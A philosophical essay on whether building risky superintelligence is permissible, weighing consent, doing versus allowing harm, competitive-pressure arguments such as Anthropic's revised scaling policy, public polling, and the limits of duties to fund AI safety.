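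A contractualist who judges complaints ex ante may find this argument hard to resist, but it also seems to justify too much. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe could instead represent the expected share of people who die. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give everybody else 1,400 years of life. Each person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The developer would be knowingly killing nearly 7.8 billion people, yet beforehand nobody could complain about their own prospects. The same difficulty arose with Rüger's hostages in opaque boxes. An ex post contractualist could object on behalf of each person killed. If a shared gamble is different because no survivors gain from other people's deaths, then we are judging it by more than each person's prospects.

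The comparison with surgery is also weak because a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would add years to her life. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He suspects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030, let alone a 95% risk, for the chance to live to 1,000. He considers it objectionably paternalistic to act on the view that they misunderstand their own interests. People may also care about things other than life expectancy, such as whether humanity continues after them.

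### When interests diverge

Bostrom recognises that the best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to benefit from a later one. His formula shows how widely the best time can vary. The figures below again assume that safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year.

| Life expectancy without AI | Best delay if today's risk is 20% | Best delay if today's risk is 50% |
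|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | 4 months |
| 40 years | 8 months | 9 years |
| 60 years | 4 years | 13 years |

A contractualist has to compare individual complaints. Suppose AI would give Ruth 30 more years of life instead of 10, and Sam 80 instead of 60, if it caused no catastrophe. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, building it adds five years to Ruth's life expectancy and takes 20 from Sam's, so his complaint is stronger and we shouldn't build it. At a 30% risk, Ruth gains 11 years and Sam loses only four, so Ruth's complaint against holding back is stronger. Their complaints are equal at a risk of about 36%, well above the 25% that Sam could accept for his own sake. That threshold would be the same if there were one Ruth and a billion Sams.

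This comparison treats Ruth's complaint about missing a benefit as the same kind of complaint as Sam's about a threat to his life. Deontologists usually think that people have a stronger claim not to be endangered by others than to receive a benefit from them. If so, Sam's objection could prevail at a much lower risk. Ruth could reply that her disease also threatens her life, but the developers didn't cause it.

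We might instead give extra weight to whoever is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching sooner, because sick and elderly people usually have fewer years ahead of them and people in poor countries tend to die younger. But this conclusion depends on how we measure misfortune. On a view he calls "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. A 75-year-old would then gain almost nothing from extra years, while a 20-year-old could lose the 50 years that matter most. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue long lives by associating old age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health.

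Contractualists can also look for an option that weakens each side's strongest complaint. Researchers could use narrower AI systems to find treatments for Ruth while delaying superintelligence for Sam's sake. Bostrom acknowledges that effective anti-ageing treatments would make longer delays worthwhile, although he doubts that new medicines would reach most people quickly. If narrower systems could provide much of what Ruth needs, she would have a weaker case for exposing Sam to the danger.

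### May anyone stake humanity's existence?

The philosopher Hans Jonas would have rejected the whole calculation. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he accepted that some gambling with other people's interests is unavoidable, but held that nobody may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He argued that humanity has no right to commit suicide, even though an individual may risk her own life. In the case of AI, the ban on staking humanity's essence could also cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their lives.

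On Jonas's view, a developer can't justify risking human extinction by getting people's consent. Even a 5% risk would be wrong if all 8 billion people now alive voted for it. The duty he describes, to ensure that humanity continues, is not owed to particular people, so a contractualist who considers only individuals' objections can't include it in what people owe one another. Jonas is closer to Frick, who thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, though Frick doesn't make ensuring its survival an absolute rule.

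Jonas also thought a political leader may stake a nation's survival to prevent a supreme evil, but not to achieve a supreme good. He would count most of what AI companies promise as improvement rather than the prevention of evil. Humanity can continue without answers to Aaronson's questions or lives of 1,400 years, so Jonas would not let anyone risk its existence to get them.

One objection to Jonas's rule is that inaction also risks human extinction. A pandemic or a nuclear war might kill everyone, and Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help to prevent both. Suppose AI would add a 5% risk of extinction but remove an 8% risk from other causes. The rule then either forbids both building AI and not building it, or requires the less dangerous option, in which case it no longer rules out gambling with extinction. Aaronson makes a similar point about campaigners against nuclear power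 in the 1970s and 1980s. They thought they were protecting the future, but he believes they made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped to cause climate change.

Jonas advised people to give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of bliss. His advice doesn't settle the matter when both options carry predictions of disaster. His defenders could say that people gamble only when they create a danger, not when they leave an existing one in place. This reply works only if there is a moral difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it.

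They could also question how large the other risks are. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so those hazards are unlikely to end it in the next decade. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are harder to assess, but developers would need evidence that these are more dangerous than AI and that AI would reduce the danger. Developers would also have to show that waiting a few years for better safety methods would be worse than proceeding now. Jonas's rule is most plausible as a demand for that sort of evidence, because a literal ban on any chance of extinction would rule out even ordinary acts such as crossing the street.

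### Does the public agree?

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would end only with both broad scientific consensus that people will develop superintelligence "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition by the campaign group Ekō.

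The signatories require both conditions, so proof that superintelligence was safe wouldn't be enough. This makes sense if people are entitled to a say in how their society changes as well as in whether they live. Häggström makes the same point when he argues that even a successful transition would disrupt every part of the labour market. The Statement doesn't specify how much support counts as strong, or whether it must come from the whole world or only from Americans.

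Polls suggest that American support is weak. At the launch, according to the blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' own polling found that 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. Pollsters have since asked about different aspects of AI:

- 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to an AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
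- 73% are concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).
- More than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).
- 68% of American voters support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026)).

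The answers depend on what pollsters ask. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is compatible with opposing superintelligence in particular. None of these polls tests whether people understand the possible benefits, so they don't show what an informed electorate would choose. But a developer who claims that the public has agreed to the risk needs evidence, and these results are evidence against that claim.

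American voters have also begun to meet Häggström's demand for elections that address AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and halt work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department could review their safety. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and one of the bill's sponsors has urged them to make a pause their first priority, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). This still falls short of consent or refusal by the electorate, since people voted on many other issues, and only about 4% of the world's population lives in the United States.

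In Russia, 59% of adults in a November 2026 survey said that fears of losing control of AI were definitely or probably justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 68% of people over 60 thought the fears justified, but only 49% of those aged 18 to 29 did. If older people stand to gain most from taking the risk soon, as Bostrom argues, one might expect them to be less fearful than the young. The AP-NORC poll fits his argument better, since younger Americans were more concerned than older ones. But someone can fear AI and still want it soon, and Bostrom points out that an old person may prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake.

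## Is building dangerous AI worse than failing to prevent it?

Suppose a company trains an AI system that kills everyone. A woman could have paid for research that would have prevented this, but she bought a new kitchen instead. Everyone would have lived if either of them had acted differently, but most deontologists would hold the company to a stricter standard. They think doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it.

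### Doing and allowing

The philosopher James Rachels denied that this distinction matters in itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, he imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act, and neither man has any justification. Police officers need less reason to enter your home than other people do, but if they break in without a good reason, they act at least as badly as anyone else. Similarly, a government that spitefully let AI kill everyone might be as bad as a company that caused the catastrophe. But people often have good reasons not to spend their money on preventing a catastrophe, and rarely have good reasons to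 cause one.

Fiona Woollard distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by tracing the sequence of facts that leads to the harm. You do harm if a fact about your behaviour is part of that sequence, and you merely allow it if your behaviour is only a condition for it. The sequence consists of what she calls substantial facts, which are mostly facts about what happened, such as the fact that a boulder rolled downhill. The fact that nobody blocked the boulder is normally just a condition. So a man who pushes the boulder kills the person below, while a hiker who could have stopped it lets her die. Woollard makes an exception for barriers that belong to the victim. If you knock down a wall that a woman built to protect herself, the wall's absence is part of the sequence.

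On this account, a company has done harm if it trains and runs a system that then releases a deadly virus. The woman with the new kitchen has only allowed harm, because her involvement is that she didn't donate.

Woollard thinks the difference matters because without it our bodies and belongings would not really be ours. Quinn had argued that if others may injure you whenever they would gain more than you would lose, your body in effect belongs to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't show why rights against harm should come first, rather than, say, rights concerning the upper half of the body. Woollard answers that others can intrude on what is yours either by damaging it or by requiring you to use it to help them, so you need both a constraint against their harming you and some freedom not to help them. On this account, a farmer in Niger has a claim that AI companies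 not endanger her life, and the other woman may keep some of her savings. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, argues that her account struggles with some clear cases of doing harm, though building a lethal machine is unlikely to be one of them.

It is no defence for a developer that nobody understands how training produced the disaster. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) describe an illusionist's box containing millions of mechanisms. You know only that if you press the button, the person in the middle of the front row will die. If you press it, you have killed her, even though nobody can explain how the box works. It is also no defence that the catastrophe was unlikely, since a poisoner whose poison had a 20% chance of failing still kills his victim if it works.

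### Investors, chip makers and governments

Many people contribute to AI without building it. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator will choose to murder civilians with them, and if the trader refuses, a competitor will make the sale. It seems he should still refuse. An investor seems to be in a similar position if she finances a system that she thinks has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and so does a company that supplies its chips.

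But *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* points out that we might blame an arms trader, but we don't blame every supply chain that made a murder possible. Someone who sells desks to an AI company is like a distant supplier. A chip maker provides something more specialised and knows what it is for, but its customers, unlike the dictator, don't intend to kill anyone. Its duty to refuse a sale is probably stricter than a donor's duty to give and less strict than the developer's duty not to build.

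Other cases involve removing a barrier to harm. A firefighter puts a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to kill the man, whereas a doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others seems only to let that patient die. Jeff McMahan explains the difference by arguing that withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if you provided the protection yourself and it either needs further help from you or hasn't started to work.

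Some companies release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model is more like opening the trapdoor of a gallows under an innocent man than like the doctor stopping the patient's treatment. You kill the man even if you own the trapdoor, because nothing threatened him before. A company could say that it has only stopped guarding the model, and McMahan's test seems to support this, since the company provided the safeguards and has to keep maintaining them. But the patient was already ill, whereas the company created the danger it was guarding against.

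A government that declines to regulate AI allows harm. Repealing a law that already restrains developers is harder to classify. Officials provided the law and must keep enforcing it, which makes them resemble the doctor. But if the law's protection belongs to the citizens, then on Woollard's account the officials do harm, like someone who knocks down another person's wall. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland classify such cases separately, as enabling harm. They think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

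A company may also discover that a system it has released is dangerous. Jason Hanna discusses a similar case, in which you poisoned a teapot this morning and can now either warn the person who will drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. He thinks you must warn the one, although you would normally save the five. If he is right, a company has to shut down its own dangerous system before addressing a larger danger that somebody else created.

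### "Others will build it anyway"

If an AI company's model kills everyone, the company has done harm even if a rival was about to release an equally dangerous one. AI companies often say that if they stopped, a competitor would build the same thing. Howard-Snyder describes a similar case, in which an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done it at the same time and in the same way. Franz still killed the prisoner, and she argues that Hans's readiness to step in doesn't make what Franz did any less wrong.

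The company has a better defence if its participation makes people safer. This is a kind of lesser-evil justification, which permits breaking a constraint when keeping it would lead to far greater harm. Franz has no such defence, because the prisoner would have suffered exactly as much at the hands of Hans.

### Adding one point of risk to remove two

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if a safety-minded company stays out of the industry. If the company joins, its own models add one percentage point to the risk, but its research and its influence on rivals remove two, leaving 9%. With 8 billion people alive, the company adds 80 million deaths in expectation and prevents 160 million.

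A constraint normally forbids harming some people to save a larger number. In a case from Philippa Foot, you are driving to a beach to rescue five people from the tide, and the only road is a narrow path with someone on it who can't get out of the way. Most people think you may not run her over, even though you would save five lives for one, a better ratio than the company's two for one.

However, the driver would kill one person for the sake of others, whereas the company adds and removes risk for the same people. Each person's chance of dying falls from 10% to 9%. The company is therefore more like a doctor offering a vaccine that has a small chance of killing you and a larger chance of saving your life.

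MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that improving everyone's prospects is enough. They borrow a case from Frances Kamm in which a town considers buying an ambulance controlled by AI. The ambulance will run over anyone in its way whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. No resident is more likely than another to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance makes each of them safer. Buying it still seems wrong, apparently for the same reason that you may not run over the person on the path.

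When the ambulance hits a pedestrian, he dies so that the patients can live. If an AI catastrophe kills either everybody or nobody, no one dies so that others can live.

| Chance | Without the company | With the company |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |
| 8% | Everyone dies | Everyone dies |
| 2% | Everyone dies | Everyone lives |
| 1% | Everyone lives | Everyone dies |

Nobody in this table dies for anybody else's benefit, so Kamm's case is a weaker objection to the company than to the ambulance. The objection would be stronger if a catastrophe might kill only some people, because the company's models could then kill one group while its research protected another. The company also lacks the consent of the people it puts at risk, and even a doctor with an excellent vaccine needs her patient's consent.

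The company may also have to remove more risk than it adds by a clear margin. Kamm points out that a bystander may not divert a runaway trolley from five people towards five others, which suggests that harm we do counts for more than harm we prevent. Suppose it counts *w* times as much. A company that adds *a* points of risk and removes *b* is then justified only if *b* is greater than *wa*. If it adds one point and removes two, *w* has to be less than 2. Perhaps *w* is close to 1 when the same people bear both risks, but the company would still need to be confident in its figures. If its safety work had only a 50% chance of removing two points and otherwise removed none, the expected benefit would just cancel the one point of added risk.

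### What the company would have to show

Anthropic has used an argument of this kind to explain why it won't promise to stop on its own. The original 2023 version of its policy on catastrophic risks committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

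Anthropic (2026) also defended the change by arguing that tests often can't establish whether a model has become dangerous, that governments have moved slowly, and that one company may be unable to provide some safeguards. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change angered many people who follow the company closely. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many of them think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

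Anthropic's defence depends first on what would happen without the company. Anthropic feared that a careful developer would pause while careless ones raced ahead. In February 2026, it conceded that this had not yet happened, though it thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company would also have to count any risk it creates by making its rivals hurry.

Several companies could each truthfully claim to make the world safer by building AI and still be doing wrong together. Suppose the risk is 10% while four companies are building AI, 11% if any one of them drops out, and 1% if they all stop. Each company lowers the risk by staying, but together they raise it by nine percentage points. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested something similar, that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation. A company in this position can hardly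 cite its competitors as a reason to continue unless it is also trying to get everyone to stop together. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by adopting commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are following its recommendations for the industry.

Governments could force everyone to slow down, but they may act too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei's own company helps set the pace that governments can't match. If Anthropic gives them less time to act, that should also count among the risks it adds.

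Someone outside the company should check the figures, because the company makes money if it is allowed to continue. Anthropic now publishes reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and in some circumstances these reports need outside review. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, though it says they must have no major conflicts of interest. As of February 2026, none of its models yet required a review. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

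The company must also lack a less harmful way to achieve the same good. A surgeon can't defend a dangerous operation by its results if a safer one would have worked. If Anthropic could remove 1.5 points of risk by studying other companies' models, without adding any, that would be better than adding one point to remove two. If it could remove only 0.8 points that way, building its own models would lower the total risk by 0.2 points more, but would expose everyone to a one-point risk that the company created. Someone who cares only about total risk would still build, but a deontologist may think the extra benefit is too small to justify creating that risk.

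### When enough is at stake

Threshold deontologists think a constraint gives way when keeping it would be disastrous enough. You may not kill one person to save five, but perhaps you may do it to save a million. The difficulty is where to put the threshold. If it is 1,000 lives, you may not kill someone to save 999 people, but you may if one more person is in danger. Defenders can reply that many real boundaries are vague. Losing a single hair never makes someone bald, but some people are clearly bald.

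Human extinction is surely above any threshold, but it is less clear whether a tiny chance of preventing it is enough to override the constraint. If we count lives in expectation, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives, which would be enough if the threshold is 1,000. A saboteur could use this reasoning to justify burning down a data centre with a guard inside. A government could use it to justify racing to build superintelligence before a rival that might use it to rule the world permanently. If such small probabilities are enough, the constraint will hardly ever restrain people who believe they are preventing a catastrophe.

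A threshold deontologist can avoid this by requiring that the disaster be likely, that the act have a good chance of preventing it, and that no milder method would do. The saboteur would almost certainly fail these tests. The company could rebuild, its rivals would carry on, and the attack might discredit people campaigning for laws that would work better.

It also isn't clear that racing is the lesser evil. Suppose racing adds a five-point risk of extinction and removes a ten-point risk of permanent dictatorship. It does less harm in expectation only if the dictatorship would be more than half as bad as everyone dying, and a lesser-evil justification requires the harm avoided to be far greater than the harm caused. The rival government can also make the same argument, and each would then be citing a danger that its own racing helps create.

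### Does the constraint forbid nearly everything?

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that an ordinary constraint against doing harm would make almost any activity wrong. When you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore who is born. Each new person will affect other people's lives and bring about further births. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so your trip will lead to roughly one fatal accident for every 100 drivers who exist because of it.

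Your drive to the supermarket will probably also prevent about as many deaths as it causes, but this doesn't help if harming people matters more than benefiting them. To show this, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a box with two magic dice inside. If you shake it, you receive a dollar, and you either save a life or kill someone, with neither more likely as far as you know. Most deontologists would say you shouldn't shake the box. Driving to the supermarket is much the same, so it seems you should stay at home and do as little as possible.

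James Lenman suggested that we can disregard effects that no conscientious person could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no single probability threshold can determine which effects we may ignore. Suppose pressing a button brings you a small benefit and has a chance of killing one person that is just low enough to ignore. If you then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people, you clearly have to reconsider. For the same reason, a developer can't dismiss a small chance of extinction.

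MacAskill and Mogensen treat their conclusion as absurd. They think the best way to avoid it is to aim our actions at improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction, because the potential benefits of such actions are on the same scale as their distant harms. But few deontologists would welcome this solution, since it would permit little besides such work.

Unruh (2023) offers a less demanding solution in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. She argues that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when an action doesn't increase anyone's ex ante risk of suffering harm. Your trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular person as to kill her, so it doesn't raise her risk, and you may go. A company that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, without any offsetting reduction, raises everyone's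 risk, so the constraint against doing harm applies in full.

The company that adds one point and removes two lowers everyone's risk, so Unruh's view seems to favour it. But this depends on assessing its models and its safety research together. If it could do the research without building the models, the decision to build them raises everyone's risk by one point. Her view also seems to remove the special objection to Kamm's ambulance, since that makes every resident safer too. Anyone who is certain that the town may not buy the ambulance will want a stronger constraint than hers.

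### Could safety work make things worse?

The safety-minded company assumes that its research reduces the risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present an argument that it might do the opposite. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks you for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will break her neck instead of an ankle, and you shouldn't give it to her. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

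- AI will eventually fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

An optimist would deny that AI is bound to fail, because safety methods might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these methods always rely on fallible people and devices, that perfection gets harder the closer we come to it, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. Suppose that without safety work, AI will certainly cause an accident that kills a million people, after which humanity abandons the technology. With safety work, there is a 99% chance of no disaster and a 1% chance that everyone dies. The safety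 work then raises the expected number of deaths from one million to 80 million.

This example depends on humanity giving up AI after the accident. If companies resumed work a year later, a million people would have died and the risk of extinction might be almost as high as before. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their argument would apply again to the next attempt, so we should withhold the chalk every time. But they admit that extinction isn't certain, since a superintelligence might ignore us. They offer the argument as a puzzle to solve.

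If they are right about some safety work, its funders may be doing harm. Suppose a foundation pays for a technique that makes models more reliable, and a company uses it to build a much more powerful system, which kills everyone. The foundation's grant is part of the sequence that leads to those deaths, much as the chip maker's sale would be. Or suppose the research prevents a minor accident that would have frightened governments into banning dangerous systems. The foundation has then removed a barrier, which Foot would count as allowing harm and Barry and Øverland as enabling it. Cappelen and colleagues also mention that AI that seems safe could attract more investment and become dangerous sooner, in which case the investors would be more directly involved than the foundation.

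Deontologists may have a reason to avoid funding safety research altogether, since a donor who refuses to fund it can only be allowing harm. Suppose a grant is equally likely to raise or lower everyone's risk of death by one in a million. If MacAskill and Mogensen are right about what the constraint against doing harm implies, making the grant is like shaking the box of dice, and the donor should buy malaria nets instead. On Unruh's view, the constraint gives the donor no special reason to refuse, because the grant doesn't increase anyone's risk in expectation. If the grant were more likely to raise the risk than to lower it by the same amount, the constraint would count against it on either view, even though the donor meant to make people safer.

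## How much must people give when their help will probably save no one?

Someone who buys a new kitchen instead of paying for AI safety research doesn't harm anyone, but may still fail in a duty to help. Most deontologists think people have such a duty and that it has limits, because helping can require too great a sacrifice and because a person may already have done enough. It is less clear whether the duty covers help that will almost certainly save nobody.

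### The drowning child, one change at a time

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. Nearly everyone agrees that you must wade in and pull her out, since you would only muddy your clothes. A gift to AI safety differs from this rescue in several ways, and changing the case one step at a time lets us see which of them matter.

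If you have only a 50% chance of reaching the drowning child in time, you still have to try, and the same seems true at 1%. But if the pond looks empty and there is only a one-in-a-million chance that a child is lying at the bottom, you don't have to ruin a $200 suit to find out. People who always waded in would spend an average of $200 million on suits for each child they saved, about 15 times the roughly $13 million that American regulators use as the value of preventing a death. If you could search the pond by pressing a button on your phone, though, you ought to press it, because even a tiny chance of saving someone can create a duty when helping requires no sacrifice.

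How much you would lose by helping matters even when you are sure to succeed. You would have to give up your suit to save a drowning child, and probably several thousand dollars, but few people think you would have to give up both legs. Perhaps you would have to give up somewhat more if five children were drowning.

Now suppose nobody is in the pond today, but a child drowns there every year or so and you could pay $2,000 for a fence. The fence would do more good than one rescue, yet refusing to pay for it seems much less bad than walking past a drowning child. This may only be a fact about our feelings. But some philosophers think you owe a rescue to the particular person who needs it, and nobody yet needs the fence in that way. AI catastrophe falls between the two cases, because we know that everyone is in danger but can't identify anyone who will die unless you give.

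The philosopher Lloyd argues that we always have a stronger duty to save people who are closer to us in time. He compares this to the special obligations that many philosophers already accept, but admits that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss the idea. If he is right, you have a stronger duty to protect people from an AI catastrophe in ten years than from one in 200 years.

### A one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone

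Suppose a gift has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping an AI catastrophe that would otherwise kall all 8 billion people. In expectation, it saves 8,000 lives. If it costs you only $200, the price of the suit, that is 2.5 cents per expected life saved, and it is hard to believe that you may refuse.

It is also hard to say why you may not refuse to give. *Distributive justice and beneficence* describes the duty of rescue as a duty to provide large benefits to others when the sacrifice to ourselves is small enough. Your gift improves each person's chance of survival by one in a million, which is worth about 21 minutes of life to someone with 40 years left. It would provide a large benefit only if it worked, and it almost certainly won't.

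Suppose you must spend up to $10,000 if that would certainly save a stranger, and proportionally less if your chance of success is lower. A stranger whom you have a one-in-a-million chance of saving could ask you for one cent. If we never add up people's claims, you owe one cent however many people are in danger. If we add up the claims of 8 billion people, you owe $80 million, so almost everybody would have to give everything they own.

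We could avoid both results by adding up people's claims but capping what anyone has to give up for strangers. You would then have to sacrifice the suit, and perhaps $10,000, but not your home. Someone who never adds up claims can't accept this solution. She can call you callous for keeping the suit, but on her view it isn't wrong, because no single person has a strong enough complaint.

We also need to know how much a person must give over her whole life. A cap on each gift doesn't settle this, because someone who has given $200 could always give another $200.

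### How much latitude does beneficence allow?

Besides the duty of rescue, *Distributive justice and beneficence* describes an imperfect duty of beneficence. This duty requires us to contribute substantially, relative to our ability, to helping people in need over our lives, but we may decide how and when.

The idea goes back to Kant, who held that we must make other people's happiness one of our own ends. No rule can specify exactly what this involves, so we have some latitude. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he warned that latitude only lets us limit one duty by another, for example by helping our parents before our neighbours, and doesn't let us make exceptions whenever we like. On a strict reading, the woman has no excuse for the kitchen. Many later Kantians are more lenient, and *Latitude, supererogation, and imperfect duties* (2023) defends a middle position, on which we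 have neither too much nor too little choice about which ends to pursue, when, and how far. Someone who cares about other people's happiness couldn't be indifferent to whether they all die, but she could express that concern by running a youth club and leave AI to others.

Singer's far more demanding view was that people must give until giving more would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieves. Noggle (2009) quotes this view in *Give Till It Hurts?* and uses the idea of imperfect duties to defend a more moderate standard.

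Richard Miller proposed another limit in *Beneficence, Duty, and Distance* (2004). He thinks you should care about needy people up to the point where caring more would put you at significant risk of a worse life, but no further. A cellist could keep a good cello but should give up luxuries she would hardly miss. Miller has a separate principle for emergencies close by, such as a child drowning in a pond. Because his general limit depends on how giving would affect your own life, under it you don't have to give more just because the danger is human extinction instead of malaria.

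Garrett Cullity starts closer to Singer. In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), he considers the argument that whenever you can save another life at a small cost, you must, however much you have already given. Each sacrifice seems reasonable to require, but together they would leave you with almost nothing. Cullity replies that we save people largely so that they can have things like friendships and projects of their own. If it were wrong to have these things while others are in need, it would be strange for us to have a duty to help people have them. So morality must let us have them too. By the same reasoning, if we should prevent extinction from AI partly so that people can go on making music and raising children, it can't be wrong to do those things in the meantime.

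A person may therefore reach a point where she has done enough. But Barry and Lawford-Smith note in *On Satisfying Duties to Assist* that people who believe this may still make an exception for catastrophic risks, because it may always be wrong to refuse to prevent them when doing so requires no significant additional sacrifice. A woman who had given half her income to hospitals might still have to sign a petition for AI regulation, but this exception wouldn't require her to give another tenth of her income.

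### Free to refuse, but not to help badly

Suppose two children are trapped in a burning building, and you can reach them only by suffering terrible burns. You may stay outside. But if you go in and could save both children as easily as one, it would be wrong to leave one behind. Theron Pummer uses cases like this to argue that we can be free not to help and yet have a duty to help effectively if we do. In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), he treats other people's needs as reasons that require us to act unless we have an adequate permission not to, based on what we would sacrifice by helping or on our freedom to run our own lives. The burns permit you to stay outside, but not to save only one child, since you would suffer them either way.

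A donor gives up the same amount of money wherever she sends it. If two AI safety groups do similar work and one is ten times as likely to succeed, Pummer's idea implies that she should choose that one, even if she was free to keep the money. Everyone has a better chance of surviving if she does, just as the second child gains if you carry both out. It is less clear that she must choose AI safety over a hospice, because the hospice's patients would lose out. She might also have a personal reason to prefer the hospice, for example if her mother died there, and switching would then be a sacrifice for her.

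If it is wrong to save one child but permissible to save neither, a person who won't save both seems to have a moral reason to save neither, which is worse for the child she would have saved. By the same reasoning, a donor who can't bring herself to support AI research might buy a boat instead of helping the hospice. One reply to this problem is that a wrong choice can deserve more praise than a permissible one. We can admire the person who ran into the fire and still think she should have saved the other child too.

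The freedom to refuse also has limits over a lifetime. Pummer concludes that many of us must provide at least as much help over our lives as we would have if we had been effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with the time and money they give. His method relies heavily on judgments about simple cases, and a review of his book *The Rules of Rescue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that his explanations have limited value for readers who don't share those judgments. This is a particular problem when applying his method to AI, since few people have firm intuitions about a one in 100 million chance of saving everyone.

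### The argument from stakes

Greaves and MacAskill offer an argument meant to work even for people who reject consequentialism. They claim that you ought to choose one of the best options when far more good is at stake than usual, no serious constraint forbids it and your own interests are minor by comparison. They also claim that the most important decisions people now face, such as how to spend charitable money, meet these conditions because they could affect the far future. They conclude that we ought to choose options that are close to the best for the far future. In *The moral case for long-term thinking* (2021), MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley similarly conclude that we must work to protect humanity's long-term prospects, because the benefits are large and we would sacrifice comparatively little.

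Wilkinson points out in *How to neglect the long term* that even this version of longtermism requires us to do what is best for the long-term future only in the most important decisions. The first premise also doesn't allow anyone to break a constraint, so a deontologist who thinks we may never kill an innocent person can accept it.

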